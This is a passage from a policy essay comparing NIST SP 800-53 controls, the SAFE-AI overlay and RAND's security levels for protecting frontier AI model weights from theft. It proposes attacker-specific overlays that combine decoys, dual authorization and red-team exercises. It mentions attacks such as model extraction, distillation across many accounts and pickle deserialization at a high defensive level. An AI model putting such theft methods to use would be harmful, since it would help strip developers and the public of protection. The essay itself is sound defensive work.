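Nearly all of these controls protect the model from unauthorized access, but the ATLAS entry that SAFE-AI cites for the threat is exfiltration through an inference API, which paying customers are authorized to use. Kressel and colleagues acknowledge in their note on remaining risk that information about a model may escape "through authorized channels during routine use". A developer that sells access to its model can't treat this as a minor remaining risk.

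The table also omits some useful controls. AC-23, the closest match for limits on bulk collection, is listed under sensitive information disclosure but not under model exposure. SC-7(10) is not among the 100 controls. The entry on insecure deserialization, the flaw behind the pickle attacks on inference servers, lists only SC-5 and SI-10, not boundary protection (SC-7).

Some of these choices probably reflect the project's origins. Several entries mention scanned forms, Google's document-processing service and the IRS, which is more concerned about receiving false data than about model theft. SAFE-AI is a good checklist for an agency that buys AI, but a frontier developer would find most of its controls already in the high baseline.

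### From attack vectors to security levels

RAND (2024) started by asking who could steal model weights. The study drew on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 staff members of frontier AI companies, and had three stages.

1. They compiled 38 attack vectors in nine categories. Five are specific to AI, including model extraction and distillation. The rest range from stolen passwords to bribery and military takeover.
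2. Experts scored each vector's feasibility from 1 to 5 for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. The score is a rough estimate of whether a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with basic security.
3. The researchers assigned each defense to the lowest security level whose attacker scored above 1 on the vector it counters, then adjusted the levels with the experts.

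Only states can plausibly carry out eight of the 38 attack vectors, and the defenses against those eight first appear at level 4 or 5. A developer worried only about criminals can leave those defenses out and spend the money elsewhere.

Level 3 shows how much this approach can differ from a baseline chosen by impact. A level 3 system should be able to withstand cybercrime syndicates and malicious insiders. The table compares some level 3 measures with the closest controls in SP 800-53.

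| RAND's measure at level 3 | Nearest control | In the high baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by several people for sensitive access to weights | AC-3(2), dual authorization | No |
| Insider threat program | PM-12, insider threat program | No (organization-wide control) |
| Decoys that attract intruders | SC-26, decoys | No |
| Sweeps of the premises for unauthorized devices | RA-6, technical surveillance countermeasures survey | No |
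| Two independent layers of security | PL-8(1), defense in depth | No |
| Limit on inferences with the same credentials | AC-23, data mining protection (partial match) | No |
| Access to weights only through software that hinders copying | AC-3 and AC-6 (partial match) | Yes, but neither requires it |
| Ongoing penetration testing | CA-8, penetration testing | Yes |
| Comparison of systems with a known good configuration | SI-7(1), integrity checks | Yes |

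The catalog has something close to most of these measures, but the high baseline omits six of the nine because NIST and RAND select measures differently. NIST selects a baseline by how much harm a loss would do. For frontier weights that harm is severe whether the thief is an amateur or an intelligence service, so the developer gets the same 370 controls and enhancements either way. RAND's levels depend on who the thief is. They first cover insiders at level 3, where RAND adds approval by several people and the insider threat program.

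RAND's recommendations are weaker against attacks through the API. Its proposed limit on inferences with the same credentials would barely have slowed the campaigns that Anthropic described in February 2026, because the distillers spread their requests over thousands of accounts. RAND's experts agreed that the feasibility of the AI-specific attacks was highly uncertain, and its researchers called for more work on the question.

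RAND's levels also don't replace the catalog. Level 3 includes implementing NIST SP 800-171, the security requirements for contractors that handle sensitive federal information. NIST derived SP 800-171 from the moderate baseline of SP 800-53, so a developer that reaches level 3 has implemented a good part of the catalog and added measures against a particular kind of thief.

### Auditors and attackers

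An overlay fits into work that organizations already do. NIST publishes procedures for assessing SP 800-53 controls, and Pillitteri and Vassilev point out that these would also work for AI systems. If an assessor has already examined a company's access controls, the company can reuse much of the evidence. Federal agencies must already follow the catalog, so an agency that wanted stronger protection for a model could require an overlay in the contract without a new law. NIST does not require anyone to use an overlay, so it would not be binding without such a clause.

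An overlay doesn't establish whether the weights are safe from a particular attacker. Suppose a developer implements all 370 items in the high baseline and adds an AI overlay. The assessment report will show that the developer carried out the controls it selected, but a board member couldn't learn from it whether those controls are enough to keep a criminal gang from stealing the model.

RAND's levels are meant to answer the board member, and they also make developers easier to compare. RAND argues that general frameworks increasingly let each organization define its own security needs, so organizations can reach very different conclusions about what good security requires. This may be acceptable when a company bears its own losses, but a stolen frontier model could harm people who had no say in how the company protected it.

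It is hard to verify that a system meets one of RAND's security levels. An assessor can check whether an export of weights needs two approvals, but no inspection can establish that a system would "likely thwart" a crime syndicate. RAND concedes that deciding which systems meet its levels is difficult and controversial, and it presents its lists as benchmarks, not as a standard or a compliance regime. If a hired team tries and fails to steal the weights, that provides some evidence, but mainly about attackers with a similar budget and skills. New tools can also let weaker attackers carry out an old attack, so a system may drop below its level even if it hasn't changed.

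Starting from the attacker is a better way to decide what to require than starting from the catalog, but the catalog is the better place to record those requirements.

### An overlay for each attacker

NIST's own rules allow the two to be combined. An overlay need not start from one of the three baselines, and any group with a common interest may write one. A group could therefore take RAND's level 3 and turn it into an overlay:

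1. State the attacker, in this case a crime syndicate or an insider.
2. Find a control for each of RAND's measures, and fill in its blanks for model weights.
3. Write new text wherever no control fits.
4. Require an exercise in which a team with that attacker's resources tries to steal the weights.

The overlay would require several people's approval by selecting AC-3(2) and entering "export of model weights, or direct access to read them" in the blank. An assessor could test this by requesting an export with only one approval. The overlay would add decoys by selecting SC-26 and specifying fake weight files that set off an alarm when someone opens them. It would need new wording to require software that hinders copying, because a developer can satisfy AC-3 and AC-6 while letting every authorized engineer download the whole file.

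A red team exercise matters because attackers combine small weaknesses in several controls, while assessors examine controls one at a time. The catalog covers these exercises in enhancement CA-8(2), but no baseline includes it. The overlay would have to specify how much time, money and inside knowledge the team gets. Otherwise a developer could claim that a one-week test by two people simulated an attack by organized crime.

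RAND expects security teams to adapt its recommendations to their own systems. If those recommendations were turned into controls, a team that has to satisfy an assessor might do only what the text requires. Writing controls would also be hardest for RAND's highest security level, which is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states, because many measures at that level involve specialized hardware and buildings. The SL5 Task Force, a private group, has drafted a standard for this level. A standard would help assessors most if it cited an existing control number wherever one fits and clearly marked what is new.

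Defense procurement could give such an overlay legal force. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 gave the Pentagon separate instructions, according to Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity Solicits Public Comment*. Section 1513 calls for a security framework for AI contractors that extends existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). CMMC checks contractors against SP 800-171, which is derived from SP 800-53, so a framework that extends CMMC would build indirectly on SP 800-53. RAND's level 3 already anticipates CMMC's highest tier. A developer that sells to the Pentagon might then have to meet requirements close to RAND's, at least for the systems that handle defense work.

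Some gaps would remain even in a combined standard. RAND left out the theft of training methods in 2024 and gave those methods their own levels two years later. It also wrote its measures for AI companies to carry out and left others to work out what governments could do. An overlay has a similar limit, because it applies only inside one organization's system boundary and can't stop distillation through a reseller.
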